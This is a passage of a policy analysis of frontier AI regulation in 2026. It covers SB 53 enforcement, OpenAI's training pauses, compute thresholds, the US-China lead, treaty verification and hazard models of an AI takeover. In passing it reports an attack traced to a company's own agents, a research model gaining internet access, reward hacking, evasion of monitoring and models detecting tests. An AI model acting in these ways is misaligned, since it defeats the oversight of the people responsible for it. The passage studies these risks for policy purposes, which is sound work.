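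Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and so has an interest in defending it, believes the bill would have covered the attack. It would at least have required outside audits from January 2026. Instead, outside investigators depended on OpenAI's permission. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May. They also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded.

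Enforcement has barely begun. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into the attack, and at the end of September he said his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026). The largest penalty is $1 million per violation (WilmerHale, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)*, 2025). A leading AI company would hardly notice that sum, though it might care about a public finding that it broke the law.

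Legal action under existing law has moved at a similar pace. By the end of September, OpenAI faced a class action in a San Francisco court. Duball reports that the suit alleges the attack broke California's computer-fraud statute. The suit required no new legislation, but a judgment could take years.

There is some evidence that companies respond before enforcement begins. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had all signed the EU's Code of Practice by August 2025, a year before the Commission could fine them. Meta refused to sign, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. The four companies that signed in full may have had to change little, because the code resembles what they already did. The code's effect would be easier to see at Meta or xAI.

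Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, gives SB 53 the more modest purpose of producing evidence about AI risks that later laws can use. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise defends compulsory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. It is too early to judge SB 53 by this standard, because California's emergency office does not have to publish its first annual summary of incidents until January 2027.

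The June 2026 order remains the clearest case of a legal measure changing what a frontier company did. Unlike SB 53, it named one company and two models, required something that anyone could check, and did not let the company decide what counted as compliance.

### OpenAI's pauses

Companies can pause AI development faster than any legislature can make them. Axios (2026) reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* that OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning on 18 August, four weeks after disclosing the attack on Hugging Face. After one of its research models gained limited access to the internet in September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). No statute in the table above took effect less than three months after the governor's signature or the final vote.

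OpenAI also now trains frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to legislatures, because OpenAI only had to decide about its own machines. It knew what had gone wrong before anyone else did, and it didn't have to persuade a rival or define its terms for a court. That narrow scope also means a voluntary pause does little to slow the whole industry. OpenAI's competitors could keep working, and OpenAI chose what to stop and when to resume, ending the second pause after only 11 days.

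The incident seems to have influenced OpenAI more than the law did. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by 24 August OpenAI was asking the state to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed. Its motives may be mixed, since a stronger law would also bind its competitors.

The pauses show that stopping is technically easy. A statute could require all frontier companies to maintain a halting system like OpenAI's and to use it when an official orders them to. Legislators would need a year or more to pass such a law, but after that the government could stop a training run about as quickly as the company can.

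### What would change this reading

A government can restrict an AI product within days if it already has the power, knows what it wants to stop and is dealing with one company. New statutes have taken longer. The fastest, California's, took a year and mostly repeated what companies had already promised. None of the four AI laws limits how fast frontier models improve, so there is no direct evidence of how long such a limit would take to pass. The years Europe needed for its high-risk rules may be a better guide than California's one year.

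This reading would be too pessimistic if the new Congress passed a binding law on frontier AI in the first half of 2027 and kept the emergency powers in it. A second serious incident might push Congress to act that quickly, as the pandemic did in 2020, though legislators would then be writing in a hurry. Evidence that a company had delayed a model or rebuilt its safeguards because of SB 53 would also suggest the reading is too pessimistic, since it would show that modest laws do more than they appear to.

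This assessment of government speed would be too optimistic if a court ruled the June order unlawful, because much of the government's speed in 2026 came from export powers that Congress never designed for this purpose. The Accord, the quickest American measure calling for new safety work from companies, will be tested sooner. It will have proved to be only a promise if some of the six companies have no outside auditor on 1 January and face no consequences.

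## How long a legal limit can hold against rivals and cheaper training

A law that takes a year or more to pass is worth the effort only if its limits then hold for a useful time. The limits become less effective as developers keep finding ways to get the same training results with less computing power, and as foreign rivals not bound by the law catch up with the developers who obey it.

### What the compute thresholds cover

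Legislators chose training compute as their measure because a company can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. Compute also used to predict capability fairly well.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the line at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times higher than the EU's AI Act. On 4 December 2026 Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. These included some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic gave no figures for individual models, but a model that took 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would fit the description:

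| Law | Threshold (operations) | Does it cover a model trained with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> | Yes |
| California SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> | No |
| New York RAISE Act | 10<sup>26</sup> | No |

The Act can also cover an efficient model because the European Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities. SB 53 has no equivalent. It does count compute used in later stages such as reinforcement learning, but that doesn't help here. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic clarified that its own figure already includes those stages.

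The state laws probably still apply to Anthropic in part. Another commenter in that discussion points out that "most" doesn't mean all, so the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If either did, Anthropic still has to publish a safety framework in California. But the framework and the reports that SB 53 requires at release only have to cover models above the threshold. Anthropic could sell a cheaper Claude model below the threshold without publishing a report, even if that model were nearly as capable.

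Kaplan expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in one training run, even if it put no limit on the speed of its own research, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The article adds that Anthropic has asked since June for a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> for large developers. If Kaplan is right, a law that only banned training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations would hardly slow the leading companies.

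### How fast a threshold ages

Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If a result needs C<sub>0</sub> operations today, the number it needs after t years is then

C(t) = C<sub>0</sub> / 6<sup>t</sup>

If the computation needed for a given result fell about sixfold a year, a result that took 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take about 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> after one year and 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> after two. It would drop below the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> after about 15 months, which is less time than New York took to get from proposing the RAISE Act to its first duties taking effect. At the threefold yearly rate that Scher and colleagues used for their proposed treaty, the same drop would take a little over two years.

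Both rates are averages from the past. If AI systems are now speeding up research, efficiency may be improving faster than either.

Compute limits can still buy some time, because efficiency is only one source of progress. Suppose the computing power in the largest training runs would otherwise quadruple each year. Together with a sixfold gain in efficiency, that makes 24 times as much "effective" compute each year. A law that froze the size of training runs would leave only the sixfold gain. Progress, measured in multiples of effective compute, would continue at

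ln 6 / ln 24 ≈ 0.56

of its former speed. Developers would take about three and a half years to get as far as they would have got in two. The freeze would slow them further if it also limited their experiments, since researchers need a great deal of computing power to find the efficiency gains in the first place.

If a regulator lowered a threshold sixfold every year to keep it up to date, after four years one that began at 10<sup>26</sup> would be below 10<sup>23</sup>, which is roughly where the European Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose. Inspectors who began with a handful of companies would then be responsible for many small developers and university laboratories. If the threshold stays fixed, more unremarkable models cross it as chips get cheaper, while efficient and dangerous ones stay below it.

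### Measuring loss or capability instead

OpenAI's Pachocki would base limits on pretraining loss. Companies would adopt common limits and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss reflects efficiency gains, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. A METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, was unsure it was exactly the right measure but called it "directionally much better than just compute".

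Kaplan thinks loss is a good research tool but a poor basis for a legal limit. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 (0.876 against 0.902), which suggests a more advanced model, but it scored only 137 on Anthropic's broad index of capability, while o3 scored 149. A ban on models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) describes a similar case at Anthropic, where three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the index.

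A company could also make its model's loss look worse at almost no cost, for example by changing how it winds down pretraining. Customers pay for capability rather than a low loss, so a company that wants a low score on a capability index has to either sell a worse product or deceive its evaluators.

Kaplan's last objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards smaller models with much more reinforcement learning, in which a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. As partial evidence he offers four recent Claude models. In automated audits, the smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19 for misbehaviour and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67 (lower is better). This is weak support, as he partly concedes, because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to suspect that it was being tested. A cap on pretraining would also restrain Anthropic.

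Anthropic would rather track several things together: a general capability index, a model's ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI research the AI does itself. These relate more directly to the danger than compute does, but they are hard to define and measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to automated research are getting harder to measure. Even a simple index depends on test conditions. Anthropic's published comparison used the best internal settings for Claude models and the public settings for OpenAI's, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. A statute would have to specify such details or name someone to decide them.

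### Measuring what a company spends

A threshold can also apply to a company instead of a model, as in Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, a Californian bill introduced on 7 December 2026. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bill would cover any developer that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past 12 months, counting computing power and staff, and has trained at least one model with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. From April 2027 such a company could use only a set share of its computing power for frontier research, and would have to wait before using a new model to automate that research. The waiting period would start when the company last changed the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), which is a practical way to decide when a model is finished. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and advised one of its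 sponsors.

Anthropic would exceed the threshold for coverage many times over. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) puts the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.9 billion, most of it for research and less than a third for serving customers. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts the bill for the third quarter alone at nearly $10 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

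A company's spending is a better guide to how hard it is pushing the frontier than the size of one training run, because spending includes experiments, failed runs and the generation of training data. Cheaper training does not lower spending much, since a company in a race tends to put the savings into more research. Auditors already know how to check accounts, though a company might move costs to a partner or a subsidiary. But a developer that copies methods others have discovered may never spend a billion dollars, so a spending threshold can slow the leading companies and miss those close behind.

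Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *RTFB* that SB 27 leaves the government to adjust the limits over time, and that they could come to include absolute limits on capability. He endorses the bill, but says that a year ago he would have worried that officials would implement it badly. Similarly, a Governor of California press release, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), recommends that the state have the power to cap recursive self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns.

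The cap on research compute has the best-developed estimate of how much time it would gain. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) calculates that limiting capabilities research to 15% of each company's compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. Companies would disclose how they use their compute, and independent auditors would check those disclosures.

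A rough calculation gives a similar result. In Larsen and Dean's sample disclosure, 64% of compute goes to capabilities research. Cutting that share to 15% would reduce research compute by a factor of a little over four. If the company's total compute quadruples every year, as Anthropic's spending on compute has, its research compute would return to its original level in about a year. It would then keep growing as fast as before, but remain about a year behind where it would have been without the cut. Larsen and Dean say a year is most likely not enough, and they would use it to put something more durable in place.

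### How far behind China is

All these estimates assume that foreign developers don't overtake the companies that obey. How long that holds depends on the American lead, and three recent estimates of the gap measure different things:

| Estimate | Gap | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | About 3 months | The best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with the best closed models on public sale, by general benchmark scores |
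| Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Downloadable models with the best models, in cybersecurity only |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | 4 to 8 months | China with the United States, in overall capability |

The machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka used scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Epoch AI's figure comes from *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). Neither was meant to measure a gap between countries. Raschka found that the best downloadable American model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind, so by that measure Amazon trails Moonshot, the maker of Kimi.

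The leading companies also have stronger models than the ones they release. In November Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 186.3 on the company's capability index, according to 机器之心, 6.9 points above Fable 5.2, the best model it had released. The score rose by 4.7 points between Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.1 in August, and at that pace a gain of 6.9 points takes about three months. Adding those three months to Raschka's three gives six, which is within the AI Futures Project's range. The sum is crude, because Chinese companies presumably have unreleased models too, but it suggests the estimates conflict less than they appear to. A lead of more than a year is hard to reconcile with any of the estimates.

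### Why a slowdown in America also slows its followers

The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up after a complete American halt, even if the American lead is four to eight months. It expects the halt to slow China too, because much of China's progress comes from American models and from algorithms that Americans discovered.

The main way of copying a model is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model to imitate a stronger model's answers to a great many questions. This is much cheaper than working out how to produce such answers from scratch. But it only works on models that already exist, and it is hard to do without being able to question them.

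In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an "industrial scale". The practice is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competitors. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (Reuters, 2026), an unnamed American official said Washington regards distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

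The size of that factor determines how much delay a national law can buy. Let L be the lead in months, and let a be the share of their normal speed that followers would keep if the leader stood still. The leader can then halt for

D = L / a

months before the followers catch up. The project's figures, a lead of four to eight months and a halt of twelve, imply that a is between one-third and two-thirds. In other words, Chinese developers would lose somewhere between a third and two-thirds of their speed.

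By the same arithmetic, with a lead of six months and a value of one-half for a, a halt could last a year. If American companies instead slow to half speed, and followers, with more to copy, keep three-quarters of theirs, the gap closes by a quarter of a month each month and lasts two years. American companies make one year's progress in that time, so the delay is again one year. If copying works in this proportional way, a milder law spreads the delay over a longer period without adding to it.

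A law's effect on the American lead also depends on which activity it slows. Delaying public release may lengthen the lead, because followers have less to copy while American companies keep improving their models in private. Requiring companies to release a model before they use it for research would give society earlier warning, but it would also let followers copy the model sooner.

The project thinks American companies are far from able to keep out a foreign intelligence service, so China might steal a powerful model soon after they build it, however large their research lead. It also thinks that lead could even grow if the companies slowed down while improving their security.

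### What chip controls have done

Export controls on chips are the main way the United States tries to slow followers directly. They have caused trouble for particular companies. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had postponed a new model after failing to train it on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, and had gone back to Nvidia's. But Chinese developers as a group have still stayed within months of the frontier.

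One reason is that the controls long covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. A Chinese company could rent Nvidia chips in a data centre in another country without importing any. The American rule of November 2026 is meant to close that route. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to these rented chips.

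If every Chinese developer slowed down that much, a in the formula would halve, and the American halt in the example could last two years. That is optimistic, because it extends one company's forecast to a whole country, and the forecast concerns a complete loss of access, which smugglers and friendly data-centre owners will try to prevent. Cheaper training also helps a country that is short of chips. The number it needs to match a given result falls to a sixth each year, though the country still falls behind on whatever takes the most computing power.

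Over time, export controls give China a stronger reason to make its own chips. American export law would not cover those chips, and inspectors could not trace them through American companies' sales records.

### What an international agreement would add

A national law can use up a country's lead over its rivals, but an international agreement that also binds those rivals removes the need for a lead. The AI Futures Project estimates that such an agreement could gain years and potentially decades. Scher and colleagues drafted a treaty that depends on the same reasoning.

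More time would also allow better rules. A risk ceiling takes years to set up and correct, so it is no use if the slowdown lasts only twelve months. A government that controls only its own companies has to guess how much safety it can require without falling behind, because that depends on what its rivals do.

The drawback is that at least one other government has to agree. Agreeing on auditors with Beijing would be harder for Washington than choosing its own. The project hopes that a domestic slowdown might lead to a deal, since China may have its own reasons to want safe AI development and could slow down too. There is no strong evidence either way.

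### How inspectors could check compliance

The project thinks embedded evaluators and the threat of prosecution should be enough inside one country. The evaluators could also use software tools. Some chips have a sealed area that can sign a statement of which program it ran. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company show mathematically that a claim about its computing is true without revealing its models or data. A company would find these tools hard to cheat without tampering with its own machines, and its staff might report it if it tried.

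A government that wants to cheat, however, can open the machines, interfere with the supply of parts and threaten anyone who talks. The project therefore calls for checks built into hardware. One is a network tap, which measures the traffic on the cables between chips. This could reveal training, because thousands of chips training a model together exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that answer customers' questions can work in much smaller groups. Engineers might also refit data centres so that the chips could run existing models but not train new ones.

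Reinforcement learning makes this distinction less clear, because the developer spends much of it running a model and grading the answers, which looks a lot like serving customers to an outside observer.

None of this equipment is ready for use on the necessary scale. The project thinks that if the two countries reached an agreement before it was, each might have to shut down most of its AI chips for a time, because neither could otherwise be sure what the other's chips were doing. Few leaders would sign an agreement that might require such a shutdown.

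### Why agreements get harder with time

An agreement also has to deal with chips that the inspectors don't know about, which the project calls dark compute. An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip of 2023, performs about 1.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations in a year of ordinary training, so a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations occupies about 8,000 of them for a year. If training efficiency improves sixfold each year, a secret project could reproduce the result with about 1,300 chips a year later and about 220 the year after that. Intelligence agencies could probably find a building with 8,000 chips by its electricity use, but they could easily overlook one with 220.

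The number of chips in the world is growing at the same time. Suppose inspectors can account for 99% of them. If there are 10 million chips, 100,000 are missing. If the total triples in the year before the agreement starts, 300,000 are missing. Since each chip can also do six times as much, the missing chips could do 18 times as much as a year earlier. An agreement that covers the factories can keep track of new chips, but it can't easily find the ones already sold, and more are sold every year before it is signed.

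Anthropic's disclosure therefore worried some supporters of a treaty. backslashN notes that the AI Futures Project's plan calls for publishing advances in algorithms, on the assumption that inspectors would be watching every cluster of chips big enough to use them. If frontier models need less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, some clusters outside the inspectors' view may already be big enough. The commenter who doubted that "most" included the largest models replied that the danger depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. He guesses that a model like Fable 5 would still take about 10<sup>26</sup> operations with this year's better methods. On that view, the problem is real but will arrive a year or two later.

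One danger of a long agreement is that countries would keep accumulating chips they were not allowed to use for research, and could use them all for research at once if the agreement collapsed. The project has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction", under which, as the name suggests, both sides would lose their chips in a collapse. That might deter a government from leaving, but it would also give each side a frightening amount of power over the other's economy.

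### A hotline for incidents

An incident hotline between the United States and China requires much less of both governments, because it involves no slowdown or verification. It lets one government quickly tell the other that a system has escaped or that an attack was not deliberate. If a swarm of agents from an American laboratory broke into Chinese hospitals, officials in Beijing would have to decide within hours whether it was an accident. The attack on Hugging Face showed that a company may not know that its own agents are responsible, so a hotline's usefulness depends on how well agents are monitored.

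A hotline also depends on someone answering. Washington and Moscow set theirs up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly messages travelled between them, and both sides later used it. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence chiefs and China declined. A line that officials tested every month with minor incidents would be more likely to work in a serious one. It would also give the United States and China some practice at exchanging facts about AI failures, which any inspection agreement would require them to do constantly.

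## How much safety extra time buys

If the American lead allows a delay of about a year, the value of a law that slows AI depends on how people use it. Researchers might learn to monitor and correct AI agents. Companies might also just run the same flawed agents for another year, which would make a catastrophe more likely.

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here for himself, thinks time will matter even if AI systems do most of the safety research. He points out that the work still has to be finished at each stage before anyone builds the next, more dangerous system. The value of an extra year then depends on how quickly safety research reduces the danger and how much danger people face while they wait.

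### Adding up risk over time

Hazard is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Probabilities can't simply be added together, since a 10% chance every month for a year can't make a 120% chance. Hazards can. If H is the sum of the monthly hazards, the probability of a catastrophe over the whole period is

P = 1 − e<sup>−H</sup>

where e is about 2.718. A hazard of 1% a month for a year gives H = 0.12 and a probability of about 11%. At 10% a month, H is 1.2 and the probability is about 70%.

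The formula can also convert a probability into a cumulative hazard. A 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to a hazard of 1.39, and a 40% chance to 0.51. When the risk is very high, a large cut in the hazard lowers the probability by a smaller proportion. Halving a hazard of 1.39, for example, lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 50%.

### Danger from waiting and danger from advancing

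State hazard is the danger that builds up each month a model is in use, because each month gives it more chances to act against its developers' intentions. Step hazard comes from moving to a stronger model whose behaviour nobody yet knows. Damon Binder, in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), credits the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

Slowing down affects the two differently. Suppose a company will build six more generations of a model over 18 months. Each new generation adds 0.1 to the cumulative hazard, and each month of use adds 0.02. The total is

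6 × 0.1 + 18 × 0.02 = 0.96

which is a 62% chance of catastrophe. If a law stretches the same six generations over 30 months and nobody learns anything useful in the extra year, the steps still contribute 0.6 but the months now contribute 0.6 as well. The chance rises to 70%. To make the delay worthwhile, safety research would have to reduce the total hazard on the slower path by more than a fifth.

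A full pause removes step hazard while it lasts, but existing models stay in use, so state hazard continues. People therefore face much less risk during an early pause than during a late one, when the models in use are already dangerous.

### Checking the figure of 1% a month

The AI Futures Project illustrates its proposed risk ceiling with an example that runs from Automated Coder, its milestone for the full automation of software engineering, to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the example, this takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Regulation reduces that chance to about 40%, which the project says is an average of roughly 1% per company per month with three frontier companies.

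The project doesn't say how many months it divided by, and the answer matters:

| Case | Chance of takeover | Cumulative hazard | Months | Hazard per company per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 75% | 1.39 | 18 | 2.6% |
| Regulated, no slower | 40% | 0.51 | 18 | 0.95% |
| Regulated, a year slower | 40% | 0.51 | 30 | 0.57% |

An average monthly hazard of "roughly 1%" fits an 18-month period. But the regulation is meant to let companies take longer when they need to, and if they took the whole extra year, the average would have to be nearer 0.6%. If three companies each ran a 1% monthly hazard for 30 months, the combined chance of takeover would be 59%. A monthly ceiling is therefore not enough to limit the total risk, which also depends on how long companies spend near that ceiling. The project expects the early months to carry less risk than the later ones, so it would set the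 maximum for any one month above the average.

### Gan's model of learning first

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has made the most detailed attempt to work out how much safety an extra year could provide. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan asks whether a government can promise both a ceiling on monthly hazard and a delay of no more than 12 months, the project's estimate of how long China would need to catch up. The 12-month limit applies to every intermediate milestone as well as the final one.

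At full speed, a company in the model puts 45% of its computing power into serving customers, 50% into research that makes AI models more capable, and 5% into safety research. Its total computing power doubles every six months, and better AI models speed up research, so capability rises slowly for a year and then quickly. The company crosses the upper half of the capability range in the last three months, when three quarters of the danger occurs.

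Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which reduces both kinds of hazard in the same proportion:

hazard = (state hazard + step hazard) × e<sup>−S</sup>

Each time S grows by about 0.69, the hazard halves. Starting early helps so much because what researchers learn from today's model also protects people from every later one.

Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, which makes a catastrophe within a month about 94% likely. Gan sets the hazard ceiling at 0.0492 a month for all three companies together, or about 1.6% a month each. The final model's hazard is 57 times the combined ceiling, so safety research has to halve the hazard about 5.8 times to reach it.

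If the company put all its compute into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months. It would be using 20 times its normal share of compute, but Gan assumes diminishing returns, so it would learn only 2.7 times as fast. Meeting the ceiling would therefore take at least 17.2 months. The company has 30 months, because development takes 18 months at full speed and 12 months of delay are permitted. It could therefore keep both promises under Gan's assumptions, but if safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy would let it keep both.

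That minimum leaves no compute for building the models, so Gan also describes a policy a company could carry out. For the first 12 months, the company stops improving its models and puts everything into safety. Then it follows the development path it would have taken at full speed, exactly a year late. Because its compute has quadrupled in the meantime, development takes 12.5% of it instead of 50%, and the other 87.5% goes to safety research.

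This policy keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At 69%, the chance of catastrophe under the policy is 8%, compared with 75% in the full-speed case. If research is as productive as assumed, the chance is 2%. Gan doesn't establish whether a better policy would work if research is between 57% and 69% as productive as assumed.

Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years, and they get nothing for the first 30 months. The five-year loss is this small only because Gan expects AI services to grow so fast that the early years contribute little to the total. He also assumes that the company's compute keeps doubling every six months throughout, but it is hard to see who would pay for the chips if the company had no customers for two and a half years.

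If the government is sure that research is as productive as assumed, the company needs to spend only 7.5 months on safety alone. It can then give 39% of its compute to customers. Customers lose 4.1% of the five-year value, but still lose about half of the value of the first two years. The chance of catastrophe is again 8%.

In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan asks whether compute for safety should come from customers or from capability research. The answer depends partly on how much a company already spends on research. According to its 2026 accounts, one frontier company devoted at least 73% of its compute spending to uses other than serving paying customers, and at that level capability research is the cheaper source. This favours rules like the project's compute floors, which take most of the compute they need from capability research.

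### The guesses behind the numbers

Gan acknowledges that the inputs are judgments. He took the 18 months, the 75%, the 40%, the three companies and the year of permitted delay from the AI Futures Project's example. He chose others himself for illustration, including an even split between state and step hazard and the assumption that half of a company's normal safety learning needs no dedicated compute.

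The most important number, the productivity of safety research, comes from one of those borrowed guesses. Gan treats the project's regulation as a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing at its usual share of compute, and calculates how productive that research must be to lower the risk from 75% to 40%. Each month must remove 8.3% of all later hazard. Over a year, that reduces the cumulative hazard from 1.39 to 0.49. The wait itself adds about 0.02, for a total of 0.51, which corresponds to a 40% risk.

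The 8% result follows from the project's guess that regulation would nearly halve the risk and Gan's assumption that a company could learn much faster by putting all its compute into safety, so it isn't independent evidence that a year would be used well. The model does show how these guesses combine and which of them matter.

Some assumptions matter less than one might think. If development takes 36 months at full speed, the policy of learning first needs research to be only 59% as productive as assumed, instead of 69%, though the five-year cost rises to 43%. Many people also think 75% is far too high, and Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%. At 10%, the same policy works at the same productivity if the ceiling is lowered proportionally, to 0.0037 a month.

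The results depend much more on whether old lessons apply to new models. If half of what researchers learn stops being useful as capability rises, learning first works only if research is about 7% more productive than Gan assumes, so the policy would fail on his own figures. Such a loss could easily happen, because a method for reading one model's reasoning might be of little use on a successor with a different design.

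Gan's model also leaves out several things a legislator would worry about. Gan assumes that the company obeys the rule and that regulators can measure hazard. China appears only as the 12-month limit. Gan also treats the danger as over once AI surpasses the top experts, on the theory that a system still under control by then can help to align its successors. If it can't, the most dangerous period begins at that point, and Gan's model doesn't cover it.

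### What a year buys under different rules

Gan also compares proposed rules. Each version of a rule in this table delays at least one milestone by a year, and none by more than that. The figures are how many percentage points each version takes off a 75% risk, and a negative number means the risk goes up.

| Rule | Productivity as assumed | A quarter as productive | Safety research improves as compute grows |
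|---|---|---|---|
| Compute floors | 58.6 | 15.3 | 70.9 |
| Pause, freed compute goes to safety | 54.8 | 20.8 | 67.8 |
| Pause, all compute serves customers | 12.3 | 6.4 | 16.6 |
| Risk ceiling | 10.5 | −24.5 | 73.7 |
| Lag on models used for research | 6.8 | −12.1 | 36.0 |

A year of delay can be worth almost 60 points or fewer than 10. Rules that move compute into safety research early do well in every column. A pause in which compute is used only to serve customers does little, because researchers learn at half their usual speed.

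The risk ceiling, which the AI Futures Project considers the best rule in principle, does surprisingly badly in the first column, partly because the simulated company carries on as usual until it reaches the ceiling. It then slows down just enough to stay there, and the risk adds up over the extra months. With weak research, it has to stay there so long that a catastrophe becomes more likely than with no rule. Learning first satisfies the same ceiling at a small fraction of the risk. A law with a ceiling would therefore work better if it also required companies to prepare before they approached it.

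The lag does poorly because it slows companies most at the end, when each month is most dangerous. This conflicts with the project's view that late delay is the most valuable kind because more capable AI can help with safety research. In Gan's model, late delay helps if safety research becomes more productive as AI improves, or if danger continues after the final milestone. Otherwise it mostly adds months of exposure to danger.

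If safety research achieved nothing, the compute floors would raise the risk by 5.4 points and the lag would raise it by 16.8 points. Few people expect that, but a company could satisfy a safety quota with work that looks good but protects nobody.

Gan also tested when a 12-month pause for safety research should begin. Under his main assumptions, starting immediately is best. If research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of the early knowledge fades, the best time to start is the tenth month. Even then, waiting lowers the risk by only about three points more than pausing immediately. A government unsure when to pause loses little by pausing early, at least if the pause doesn't use up time it will need later.

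### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

A regulator has to write its rule before it knows how dangerous AI will be, and the companies usually know more than the regulator does. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies what kind of rule performs best under these conditions.

In the paper's model, a technology is either beneficial or harmful, and nobody knows which. People can learn more by scaling it up, but they can't undo the scale-up if the technology turns out to be harmful. They can also learn by waiting, which postpones any benefits. The company may ignore some of the harm to others, or gain an outsized share of any success, so it tends to scale up faster than society would like. The regulator doesn't know how the company learns or exactly what it wants.

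An adaptive speed limit caps how far the company can scale the technology by each date. The regulator bases the cap on the path it would choose if it ran the technology itself with the information it has, and adjusts how fast the cap rises as evidence comes in. Below the cap, the company pays no tax and can do as it likes.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule gives a better worst-case guarantee than the cap. If the company knows no more than the regulator, no rule can do better than the regulator's own preferred path, so no rule can guarantee a better result than that. The harder part of the proof shows that the cap never does worse. A company stays below the cap only because it might soon learn something that would make it regret going faster. Since the company wants speed more than society does, any reason strong enough to make it hesitate is strong enough for society too.

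They also prove that, if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, this is the only such rule that a regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway. A rule that adds a bonus for scaling right up to the cap could offer the same guarantee, but the regulator would later want to withdraw the bonus so that a company with private bad news would stop sooner.

The proof assumes one company, no foreign rival, and a regulator that can see exactly how far the technology has advanced, enforce the cap perfectly, and work out its own best path. For AI, working out that path is most of the difficulty. Even the best guarantee a rule can offer may be very weak. The main version of the model is about learning whether a technology is harmful, but the result also holds if people can use the time to make a harmful technology safe.

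For a statutory waiting period of 60 to 90 days to work as an adaptive speed limit, legislators must give officials the power to lengthen it when a model misbehaves and shorten it when the evidence is reassuring.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. When he adds safety tests to his model, the best plan changes from a fixed launch date to a policy of launching soon if the system keeps passing and waiting if it keeps failing. The simulated tests improve the outcome even though they are crude and can identify a terrible system but usually can't tell a 10% risk from a 20% one. Bostrom adds that the tests help only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results.

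### Unused compute and ideas

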